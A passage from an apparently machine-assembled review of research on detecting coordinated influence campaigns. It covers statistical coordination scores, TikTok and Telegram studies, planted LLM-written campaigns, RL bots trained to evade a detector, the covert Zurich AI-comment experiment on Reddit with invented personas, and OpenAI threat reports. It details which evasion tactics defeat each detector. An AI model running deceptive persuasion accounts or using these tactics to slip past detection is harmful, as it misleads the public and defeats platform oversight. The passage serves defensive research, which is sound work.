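*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + 100,000)

where *b* is the number of draws at least as similar as the real pair. A small *p* means that chance rarely produces such a resemblance.

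In the Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same cosine similarity in their hashtags, about 0.74, so a single cutoff would have treated them alike. But fewer than 1 percent of the random draws were as similar for the less active pair, compared with more than 90 percent for the busier pair.

Silva and colleagues then multiplied the *p*-values across the three traces and all of an account's partners, and ranked the accounts by the result. The average AUC over nine operations was about 0.75. It was 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but 0.60 for one Iranian operation and 0.34 for another, where the comparison accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

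These figures cover only accounts with at least ten qualifying posts and at least ten different items that other people also used. About half of the operations' accounts and fewer than 4 percent of the comparison accounts met this standard. If each of the contractor's accounts posts only one note about the hospital, this method cannot score any of them.

### Adding time

Two people who share an obscure link within a minute of each other are more suspicious than two who share it a month apart. Many studies therefore count only actions within a fixed window, but a window that suits reposts may be too short for hashtags. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, let the evidence fade gradually instead. Each time two accounts use the same item, the strength of their connection grows by

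e^(−*βt*) / (*m* − 1)

where *t* is the time between the two actions, *m* is the number of accounts that used the item and *β* sets how fast the evidence fades. If *β* is 0.1 per minute, the top of the fraction is 0.82 for actions two minutes apart and 0.002 for actions an hour apart. Reposts, hashtags, links and mentions each get their own network and their own *β*, and a clustering program then looks for groups across all four.

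The team compared 20 methods on 26 operations from Twitter's published data. The combined method ranked best at producing large clusters made up mostly of operation accounts, with an average rank of 3.1. A simpler method that looked only at which users were mentioned around the same time had an average rank of 3.4, and it scored slightly higher than the combined method when the researchers averaged six measures. Combining traces is useful mainly because an analyst need not guess in advance which one a campaign will leave. For instance, a method based only on shared reposts failed on the Iranian campaigns.

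The best cluster often contained few accounts from outside the operation, but only some of the operation's own accounts. The program also puts every account into a group, even if the accounts in that group have little to do with one another.

### When a group is too faint to find

A tight cluster can look like a discovery even if it arose by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out how strong a campaign's signal must be before any method can detect it. They give each pair of accounts the score −ln *p* − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts and some higher value μ for accounts in the campaign. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if μ is below roughly

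√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

For thirty accounts among 10,000, this limit is 0.63. In their model, about 16 percent of the campaign's pairs would then have a *p*-value below 0.05, compared with 5 percent of other pairs. Exploiting such a fairly weak signal could require checking every possible group of thirty accounts, which no computer could do. The simplest fast method, adding up the scores of all pairs, would need a μ of about 16, at which 84 percent of the campaign's pairs have a *p*-value below 0.05. Other fast methods can work with a smaller μ.

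Combining several traces makes the task easier. If *M* traces are independent and equally informative, the signal required from each falls by a factor of √*M*, so using four traces halves it. Averaging many messages gives the same gain, and in both cases the gain is smaller if the errors are correlated.

The researchers tried fast methods on 26 real operations. The methods returned unusually dense groups for nearly every trace, including cases where the group was not the operation. Density alone is therefore poor evidence that an analyst has found a campaign.

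The answer also depends on what counts as chance. One of their reference models preserves each account's daily routine, so two people who both post after dinner don't look coordinated for that reason. Another preserves the speed at which each item spread, which allows for many people reacting to a viral post at once. For most traces, changing the reference model changed whether a campaign was detectable. They also cite work by Pantè and colleagues that re-examined claims of cooperation between different states' operations. When the comparison included ordinary accounts, the statistical evidence for that cooperation disappeared.

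### Short videos

Deciding whether two posts are the same is harder on video platforms, because a user can crop a clip, write a new caption or put different footage beside it. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) looked for coordination in 793,000 videos posted in August and September 2024 about the American election.

Identical hashtag sequences led to 68 accounts whose names all began with the name of the same presidential candidate. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, often with the same footage, and more than a third of the videos had computer-generated voices. Shared web addresses led to a different group, which grew from 16 accounts to 33 and promoted a film about another candidate. Those accounts used no hashtags, so the hashtag search could not have found them.

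Other traces mostly picked up ordinary behaviour. Transcripts matched because thousands of people had reused the same clips from rallies and news programmes, and comments matched because people were responding to the same video. Users who replied to the same people were committed partisans who showed no sign of a common plan.

By looking for synchronised posting, the researchers found commercial schemes as well as political ones, including one that sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise. They also found accounts with similar names that used identical captions to appeal for donations to families in Gaza. They consider this a likely case of inauthentic coordination, but most of the accounts had their own donation links, and families in need might also copy an appeal that had worked for others.

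Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, had similar trouble with 24,463 TikTok videos from the weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. About half the users had chosen the same music as someone else, partly because TikTok suggests popular tracks. One large cluster formed around a dance song that supporters of the far right had adopted, and a smaller one around a left-wing track. The accounts showed no clear signs of automation and stayed active after the election. Hashtags linked some users who criticised a party to its supporters, because both had used the party's name.

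The German study also found other suspicious groups, such as accounts with matching usernames that posted clips from talk shows and went silent after the vote. Neither TikTok study had a list of confirmed campaigns, so neither could measure how many it missed or how often it was wrong.

### What takedown labels cannot settle

Nearly all the accuracy figures for Twitter come from tests on accounts that the company itself had caught. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) supplies both these accounts and the comparison accounts for several of the studies. The weakness of Twitter's labels therefore affects the studies of coordination networks as well as the behaviour-change study.

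Evaluations of networks also risk being circular. Twitter never fully explained how it identified the operations. If its investigators followed shared links and reposts from one account to the next, a network built from the same traces would naturally identify the same accounts, and a high AUC would show only that two similar methods give similar results. An operation that avoided leaving those traces would be missing from the data.

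*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, with 495 million posts, by looking for identical or nearly identical text. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) also found campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated reposting. These tactics are clearly widespread, but they are also the easiest to detect, which may contribute to the common impression that campaigns are crude. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that its classifier did worse on campaigns it had not seen before and on legitimate communities.

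TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts that Luceri's team considered suspicious. The team interprets this as a gap in enforcement, but TikTok might also have investigated some of the accounts and found that they belonged to real supporters. Data collected from outside the platform cannot show which explanation is right.

Some researchers look for labels that don't depend on a platform's judgement. *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites a study by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues whose labelled examples were accounts that posted in unison and then immediately deleted their posts. This behaviour is hard to explain innocently, but it identifies only campaigns that use this tactic. Researchers can also plant their own campaign, which lets them test detectors against text written by language models.

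### Coordination, automation, deception and harm

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's definition of it as groups of accounts working together "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". The term implies both that the accounts work together and that they mislead people about who they are. Outside researchers can rarely check whether accounts are misleading people, so many study "coordinated behaviour", meaning exceptional similarity between accounts, whether or not the accounts are authentic.

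Similarity does not establish even the first claim. The table separates what a network measures from what people often infer from it.

| Case | Similar traces | Coordinated | Automated | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents react to the same news | Often | No | No | No |
| Parents plan their posts in a group chat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An app posts for people who signed up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
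| A contractor types thirty notes from supposed parents | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| One person invents a single false identity | No | No | No | Yes |

The contractor's row is marked "perhaps" because a careful operator can give each account its own links, phrases and hours. The parents in the group chat have no reason to hide and may all share one petition within minutes. A stricter cutoff would therefore stop flagging the contractor's accounts before the parents'. Fans who promote a singer's new record together would be as easy to flag as the parents.

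A campaign run by software instead of people might still be detectable. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which agents run by language models coordinated in familiar ways without human guidance.

An investigator needs evidence about identity and disclosure to establish deception, because an openly partisan campaign may coordinate thousands of people and still tell readers who is behind it. A coordination network supplies only one of the four kinds of evidence that Malkamäki and colleagues propose combining.

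A deceptive campaign may do little harm because it may reach almost nobody. Di Marco and colleagues estimated how much coordinated accounts helped to spread posts. They found little influence in the 2019 British election. Results varied widely in simulations based on state-backed operations, and several operations spread content at least as far as an equal number of accounts chosen for their central positions in the network. Both estimates measure reach, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

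*MoltGraph* (2026), which studies coordination on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, recommends treating a detected pattern as a risk signal and having people examine the evidence before anyone draws conclusions about intent. On the hospital forum, it would help to know whether one person controls several accounts. The forum's operator might find this in login records, which outside researchers seldom have. That evidence would clearly distinguish Anna and Ben from Cara and Dan, although the two pairs have almost the same similarity score.

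## Experiments with planted campaigns

A planted campaign is one that researchers create and insert into real or simulated data, so they know exactly which accounts belong to it. Researchers can't be this certain with platform data. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), for example, describes a test in which the researchers had to assume that Twitter had found every campaign on each topic and every account in it.

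Planting a campaign lets researchers measure recall exactly, because they know all its members. But the real accounts around it may include other campaigns that nobody has discovered, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. Simulating the other accounts as well removes this doubt, but then the test depends on how realistic the simulation is. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tried both approaches with the messaging service Telegram.

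### Fictional campaigns among real channels

A Telegram channel sends its messages to all its subscribers, and other channels can forward them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted in English or Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran. Telegram moderates little and doesn't publish lists of removed accounts, which researchers usually use as labels.

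The researchers then added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the campaign posts. Each campaign channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some concerned invented organisations, such as a relief group accused of diverting aid, and others were vague rumours with no distinctive name.

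The 20 configurations differed in wording, timing, size, number of posts and use of links. Some ran in a calm fortnight and others during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war of June 2025. The researchers generated each configuration three times, with new text and different channels to imitate.

They tested five kinds of detector, each of which looks for a different resemblance between channels.

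| Detector | What links two channels |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour |
| Shared links | The same link within an hour |
| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute intervals, more often than the channels' activity predicts |
| Similar words | Posts with largely the same words and word pairs within six hours |
| Similar meaning | Posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours, even in different languages |

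For the last of these, a small language model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two posts match if the cosine similarity between their lists is at least 0.85.

### Scoring a channel

Simply counting matches does not work well, because large news channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts. In the researchers' first tests, these channels ranked above the campaign. They therefore divided the number of matching message pairs, *c*, by a measure of how much the two channels post:

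*w* = *c* / √(*n*₁*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two channels' post counts. A channel's score is the sum of *w* over its five strongest ties.

Suppose two campaign channels each publish 14 posts a day, and four of one channel's posts match four of the other's. Then *w* is 4/14, or 0.29. Two news channels with 200 posts a day each and ten matching pairs have more matches, but their *w* is 10/200, or 0.05. A campaign channel with five ties like the first would score about 1.4. The real channels measured in a calm week had a median score of 0.14, and 90% scored 0.44 or less.

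The formula works better for busy channels than for people who rarely post. If two accounts on the hospital forum each post one note and the notes match, *w* is 1, whether the accounts belong to the contractor or to two sincere parents who made the same point.

### Paraphrase, timing and links

The table gives the AUC for half of the configurations. Unless otherwise noted, the campaigns have ten channels that spread their posts over six hours and publish four campaign posts a day.

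| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical posts within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases in English and Russian | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
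| Paraphrases, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased rumours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased rumours, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Rumours in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors each depend on a single habit of the campaign. Identical-text detection is perfect against copied posts but falls to chance or below when each channel posts its own paraphrase. Synchrony detection fails when the posts are hours apart, and link detection works only if the posts contain a link. Comparing words is more robust, but it works less well when the campaign is small, when a war fills the channels with similar news, or when the claim contains no unusual name.

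Comparing meanings gave an AUC of 1.00 in all 18 configurations with four campaign posts a day. Mixing languages made no difference, because the language model places a Russian post close to its English equivalent.

This is far better than the near-chance result that Luceri and colleagues got for similar text on real Twitter operations. The studies differ in platform and method, but the planted campaigns may also have been unusually easy to detect because each channel devoted more than a quarter of its posts to the campaign's claim. A real operation may spread its effort over many subjects.

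### Quiet campaigns

With one campaign post a day, similarity of meaning still gave an AUC of 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for posts in each channel's own voice. But an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found, on average, one campaign channel when the posts were paraphrases and 0.3 when they were in each channel's own voice.

An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6 percent of the ordinary channels rank above a given campaign channel. With 195 ordinary channels, that is about 12, enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 rank above it.

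The scoring formula roughly explains why this happens. If one post in eleven matches, *w* is 0.09, and five such ties add up to 0.45. That is almost exactly the level that a tenth of the real channels exceeded in the calm week. Watching longer would probably not help much, because matches and posts accumulate at the same rate.

### False alarms by political perspective

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80 percent of the campaign channels, then counted how many ordinary channels it wrongly flagged. The meaning-based detector flagged at most 0.3 percent of ordinary channels in tests against campaigns with four posts a day, but 16.6 percent against the quiet campaign in which channels used their own voices. With 195 ordinary channels, the latter rate would mean about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

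These false alarms were concentrated in certain political groups. The detector flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29 percent of those that collect open-source intelligence, and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16 percent of pro-Russian channels, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones.

The detector that compares words showed a different pattern. During the war, it flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels and 56 percent of the open-source intelligence channels, but only 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Neither detector used any information about politics. Channels that relay the same agencies or official statements resemble each other, and which political groups show the most resemblance depends on the news and on the kind of resemblance the detector measures.

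The exact percentages are uncertain. There were only eight Israeli channels, and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves. Some state-aligned channels may really coordinate, but the test treats every channel the researchers did not plant as ordinary. A site also couldn't choose its threshold this way, because it would not know when it had caught 80 percent of a campaign. Still, a site that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns could end up investigating some political communities far more than others, and an average false alarm rate would not show the difference.

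### A background that looks like a campaign

For the second approach, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation of Telegram, which they call a digital twin. It replays the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels and uses Qwen2.5-72B to generate the messages of 100 others. When one of those 100 channels is active, the model receives the channel's description, eight of its real posts and a feed of recent messages, and its output determines what the channel posts or forwards.

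The twin followed events fairly well. Over 24 days in June 2025, its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the twin's number only tripled, while the real number rose more than tenfold. A simple classifier could also distinguish simulated posts from the same channels' real posts, with an AUC of 0.96.

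When the researchers planted campaigns in the twin, every detector failed. The detector for similar meaning had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61 in six runs, even though two of the three set-ups used a kind of paraphrase campaign that it had detected perfectly among real channels. To catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar. Even without a campaign, their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. (Scores can exceed five because one post can match several others.) All the simulated channels reacted to the same official messages, and the same model wrote all their posts, so the whole platform looked coordinated.

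The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than before, about 45 a day instead of ten. By the formula, this alone would reduce the score from the campaign posts to about 0.4. Among real channels, a campaign with that score would be about as hard to find as the quiet campaigns, but would still rank above most channels. In the twin, a score of 0.4 is far below the ordinary level.

The mathematical limits that Iannucci and colleagues derived do not apply here, because they assume a reference model that accounts for all the ordinary reasons accounts act alike, so that accounts outside the campaign are otherwise independent. A reference model for the twin would have to include the shared habits that come from the language model itself.

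Other simulations may have the opposite problem. Orlando and colleagues planted ten campaign agents among 40 ordinary agents based on real Twitter users from two opposing political camps. The average similarity between posts was about 0.9 within the campaign and 0.6 among the ordinary agents. They did not test a detector, but this campaign should be easy to find, since its members all promoted the same candidate and hashtag. A detector's accuracy in a simulation therefore depends heavily on how varied the simulated population is, and researchers should measure this variation before trusting the result. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted campaigns among as many as 100,000 simulated users, but they measured changes in opinion, not detection.

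The same problem could arise on real platforms, because ordinary posts may become more alike as more people use language models to write them. Comparing meanings may then be less useful, but other traces, such as posting speed, might still work. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents coordinated campaigns on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. These campaigns could produce thousands of posts within minutes, a speed that is conspicuous whatever their content.

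### Channels that a campaign persuades

In some runs, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let campaign posts appear in the feeds of ordinary simulated channels. These channels forwarded campaign posts at most five times per run, but they wrote 24 to 50 posts of their own that repeated the campaign's claim. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none repeated the claim.

A detector that compares meanings has trouble with such channels. When an ordinary channel restates the claim, its post can match posts from several campaign channels, so the channel gets the same kind of strong ties that the campaign's members have with each other. As a campaign persuades more people, more innocent accounts resemble it. In the hospital debate, for example, a real parent might read the contractor's notes, find the argument about savings convincing and repeat it.

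The experiment provides only weak evidence for this effect. In each of the two runs with paraphrases, 15 ordinary channels repeated the claim, and the detector flagged 11 of them, or 73 percent. But it flagged about 54 percent of all ordinary channels, and with only 15 channels the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that account histories, changes in network position and the direction of influence could help separate a campaign from the people it has persuaded. In the parent's case, older posts might show that she opposed the closure until the notes appeared.

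### How realistic the planted campaigns were

The Telegram experiment probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The model wrote the campaign channels' ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, which came mostly from Russian state outlets, so even these posts may have been unusually alike. The claims were also fictional, so no ordinary channel was already making them. In the hospital debate, many residents might already be arguing that the closure would save money, and their posts would match the contractor's.

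In the campaigns where each channel used its own voice, the model sometimes failed to rewrite a post, so 3 to 6 percent of the campaign posts were exact copies. This smaller flaw may help explain why comparing words worked better against the quiet version of these campaigns than against quiet paraphrases (0.87 compared with 0.75).

The test was also too limited to show how well a detector could perform. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, so a detector that looks for sudden changes in an account's behaviour would have had nothing to compare. Real operators often use older accounts. All the text came from one model, and the campaigns did not adapt to the detectors.

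Real operators can also be more careless than planted ones. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) describes the ChatGPT bot network that Ariyarathne and colleagues later used in one of their tests. Detectors of machine-written text could not tell its accounts from human ones, but the accounts replied to and reposted each other so much that they formed a dense cluster.

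### Bots among old Reddit conversations

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) planted individual accounts instead of channels. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real users of six news forums on Reddit, and added 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, whose task was to spread disinformation while also discussing other news. They then trained 11 detectors on 70 percent of the accounts, tuned them on 20 percent and tested them on the remaining 10 percent.

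A program that called every account human would have been right about 66 percent of the time. A detector that used only text was right 51 percent of the time, and one that combined text with profile information reached 68 percent. Detectors that used only profile information, such as posting frequency, reached 71 to 78 percent. The best detector, which also used the network of who had replied to whom, reached 90 percent.

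That last result is partly an artefact. The real users had written their comments before the bots existed, so bots replied to people but no person ever replied to a bot. A detector could learn this pattern without recognising anything suspicious. When Qiao's team tested this by reversing the direction of some replies at random, performance fell at first but recovered when they reversed more. Replies from people to bots are also fairly rare in real data (0 to 15 percent of interactions in the three collections the team examined), so the pattern is exaggerated but not entirely unrealistic.

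Qiao and colleagues also asked language models to identify the bots from their text. GPT-4 Turbo was right 39 percent of the time without examples and 71 percent with five. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

### A live test with human participants

Researchers who run their own platform can let people reply to planted bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment of this kind. It involved 225 consenting participants, 86 of them active, and 80 bots in four campaigns promoting positions such as a wealth tax. The programs controlling the bots had learned by trial and error to gain influence while avoiding an automatic detector.

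Ten versions of existing detectors, none trained on data from this experiment, had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.68. The best score is misleading because that detector flagged every account, and about half of them were bots.

The participants also reported accounts they suspected. When the researchers gave more weight to reports from more accurate participants, the reports had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.51. A site could do the same only if it regularly checked how often each user's reports were right. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and these made up most of the misses. The reports and the detectors often flagged different accounts, which suggested combining them might help.

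Retraining the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment raised the best single detector's F1 to 0.75. La Gatta and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for their best combination of detectors and human reports, but this can't be right given the precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746 they list, because F1 cannot exceed the average of the two. Another combination has consistent figures, with a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.76. The same method without the human reports had a precision of 0.83 and the same recall, so the reports removed some false alarms but did not help find more bots.

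A site facing a new campaign would not have the labels that this retraining required, so the researchers also tried retraining the detectors each day on the accounts that participants had reported so far. This often worked about as well as retraining on correct labels, but not reliably. One detector's F1 fell on the second and third days before rising to 20 percent above its original level on the fourth.

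## Case reports from platforms, laboratories and a covert experiment

In a planted campaign, researchers decide how the accounts behave and who sees them. Documented cases involve real audiences and operators who make their own mistakes. These cases can show which evidence exposed a campaign, or why people missed evidence they already had.

### Stop the Steal on Facebook

After the US presidential election of November 2020, supporters of Donald Trump rallied around the slogan "Stop the Steal", claiming that fraud had cost him the election. A Stop the Steal rally preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. An internal Facebook task force later examined how the company had handled the movement, and BuzzFeed News published the task force's report in full in April 2021.

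The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night, and Facebook disabled it because its comments contained so much hate and incitement. Hostile comments therefore did provide an early warning once someone looked at the whole group. But new groups quickly replaced it, and at the movement's peak they made up almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook. The company judged each group separately and could remove one only when its violations passed a threshold. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule, "even if they were surrounded by hate, violence, and misinformation". Facebook had also classified Stop the Steal differently from the later "Storm the Capitol" events, so its staff could not count violations across the two.

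The way the groups grew was more revealing than any single post. Invitations brought in 67 percent of new members, and 0.3 percent of the inviters sent 30 percent of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of the 137 also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day, but the groups still grew substantially.

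The task force also identified the 6,450 users who posted most heavily in the movement's language. About 62 percent of them had messaged one another or engaged with each other's posts, which the task force took as a sign of a cohesive movement. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because heavy posters on any popular cause are likely to interact.

Much of the growth was also spontaneous. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82 percent of inviters invited fewer than ten people. Most of the groups' administrators were real people using authentic accounts, so Facebook's rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour did not cover them. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that the company's focus on fake accounts hindered its response when real people were involved. The task force wrote that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

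It proposed a broader definition of coordination, consistent records of enforcement, and a range of responses, from slowing a group's growth to removing it. Facebook had already tried some of the milder measures on the Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal. When people flocked to a new group after a ban, for example, the company limited that group's features. The task force believes such lessons largely explain why the Patriot Party stayed smaller. But only 1.1 percent of the members of the Stop the Steal groups Facebook acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against, so the new party may simply have had less appeal.

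Judging whole movements could also harm legitimate ones. The task force acknowledges that a human rights movement might recruit in the same way, and that on election night it was very hard to tell a coordinated effort from frightened people expressing themselves freely. It therefore treated rapid growth as a warning sign only alongside hate and incitement. This protects peaceful movements, but the same rule would not flag the contractor's thirty courteous notes about the hospital.

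### Covert AI comments on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, the Reddit forum that several of the conversation studies used. The researchers first messaged the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators made their public announcement on April 26, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026).

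The researchers describe their method in an anonymous, unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the program generated 16 replies, and a language-model judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

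The team used 34 accounts and made 1,783 comments, according to 404 Media's first report, which Administrata reposted. Jaidka and Ahmed studied a smaller archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Deletions may explain the difference, since hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit soon after the announcement.

The moderators learned of the experiment only from the researchers. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the company had not known about it either. The Zurich team reports that users never suggested that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it and kept quiet. The moderators' announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), had to assure users that discussing the fake accounts there would not break the forum's Rule 3.

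The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (62 percent), hiding their posts from other users. This agrees with the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active. Even so, nobody realised that the accounts belonged together. It is unclear what triggered the filters or how many sincere newcomers they hide in the same way.

A coordination network might not have linked the accounts. The archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts rarely posted in the same discussion. The comments also shared no message, because each one argued against whatever the original poster believed. A detector that looks for similar meanings would have had little to match.

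The accounts did have a common style. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 75 percent cited outside sources such as laws or studies, 65 percent appealed to personal experience, and 43 percent claimed an identity, such as a profession. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, so Jaidka and Ahmed describe the pattern as the covert accounts' signature.

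It is uncertain whether this signature could have exposed the accounts. The human comments came from other studies, not from the same threads, and nobody has tested how many ordinary users write similarly. Jaidka and Ahmed also count disagreement, present in 93 percent of the comments, as part of the pattern, but the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge it.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had small language models answer 180 archived threads from the same forum while playing eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right one. The models stayed in character so consistently that he recommends looking for accounts whose manner hardly varies between subjects. A person with firm opinions and a settled style might also fit that description.

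### Persuasion figures and consent

On Change My View, users give a "delta" to a commenter who persuades them. The abstract compares how often the AI and human comments earned one.

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

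These figures come from an early draft, never published in a journal. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the AI had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. If people who gave a delta were less likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the AI's success rate. The researchers later counted 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent. That is about half the average of the three AI rates in the table, though comments that Reddit had hidden had little chance of earning deltas.

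The AI comments may still have been more persuasive than the average human comment. But the first two intervals are almost the same, so there is no sign that guessing people's personal details helped. The accounts also invented life stories, so some of their success may have come from readers' sympathy or trust. A delta also doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted.

The invented stories caused much of the anger. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

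The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators also accused the team of switching to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The researchers replied that the test would be realistic only if people were unaware of it, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

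Many outside researchers disagreed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University feared that members would no longer trust they were debating people. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands.

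Less harmful methods exist. OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its members. That method can't test whether anyone would notice a live campaign, but La Gatta and colleagues tested planted bots live with people who had agreed to take part.

### What an AI company can observe

When an operator uses a hosted chatbot to write its posts, the company that runs the chatbot can see the requests as well as the finished text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the company's approach as looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions with a model.

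Two cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, show why this helps. In one, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The users sometimes generated short comments in batches, which were then posted by X and Telegram accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world. OpenAI could see that the comments came from the same batch, while a platform would have had to work out that the accounts were connected. The contractor in the hospital debate might similarly ask a chatbot for all thirty notes at once.

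In the other case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". These suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

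This programme came to light through the user's paperwork, but an official may exaggerate when reporting to superiors. OpenAI gives a similar warning about two scams in the same publication. Its main evidence there was what the scammers had typed, and it could not verify their earnings. For the Chinese programme, OpenAI also searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics, which makes the account more credible but does not confirm the programme's scale.

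Other cases combine similar kinds of evidence:

- **Workflow:** OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed how to keep the operation secret.
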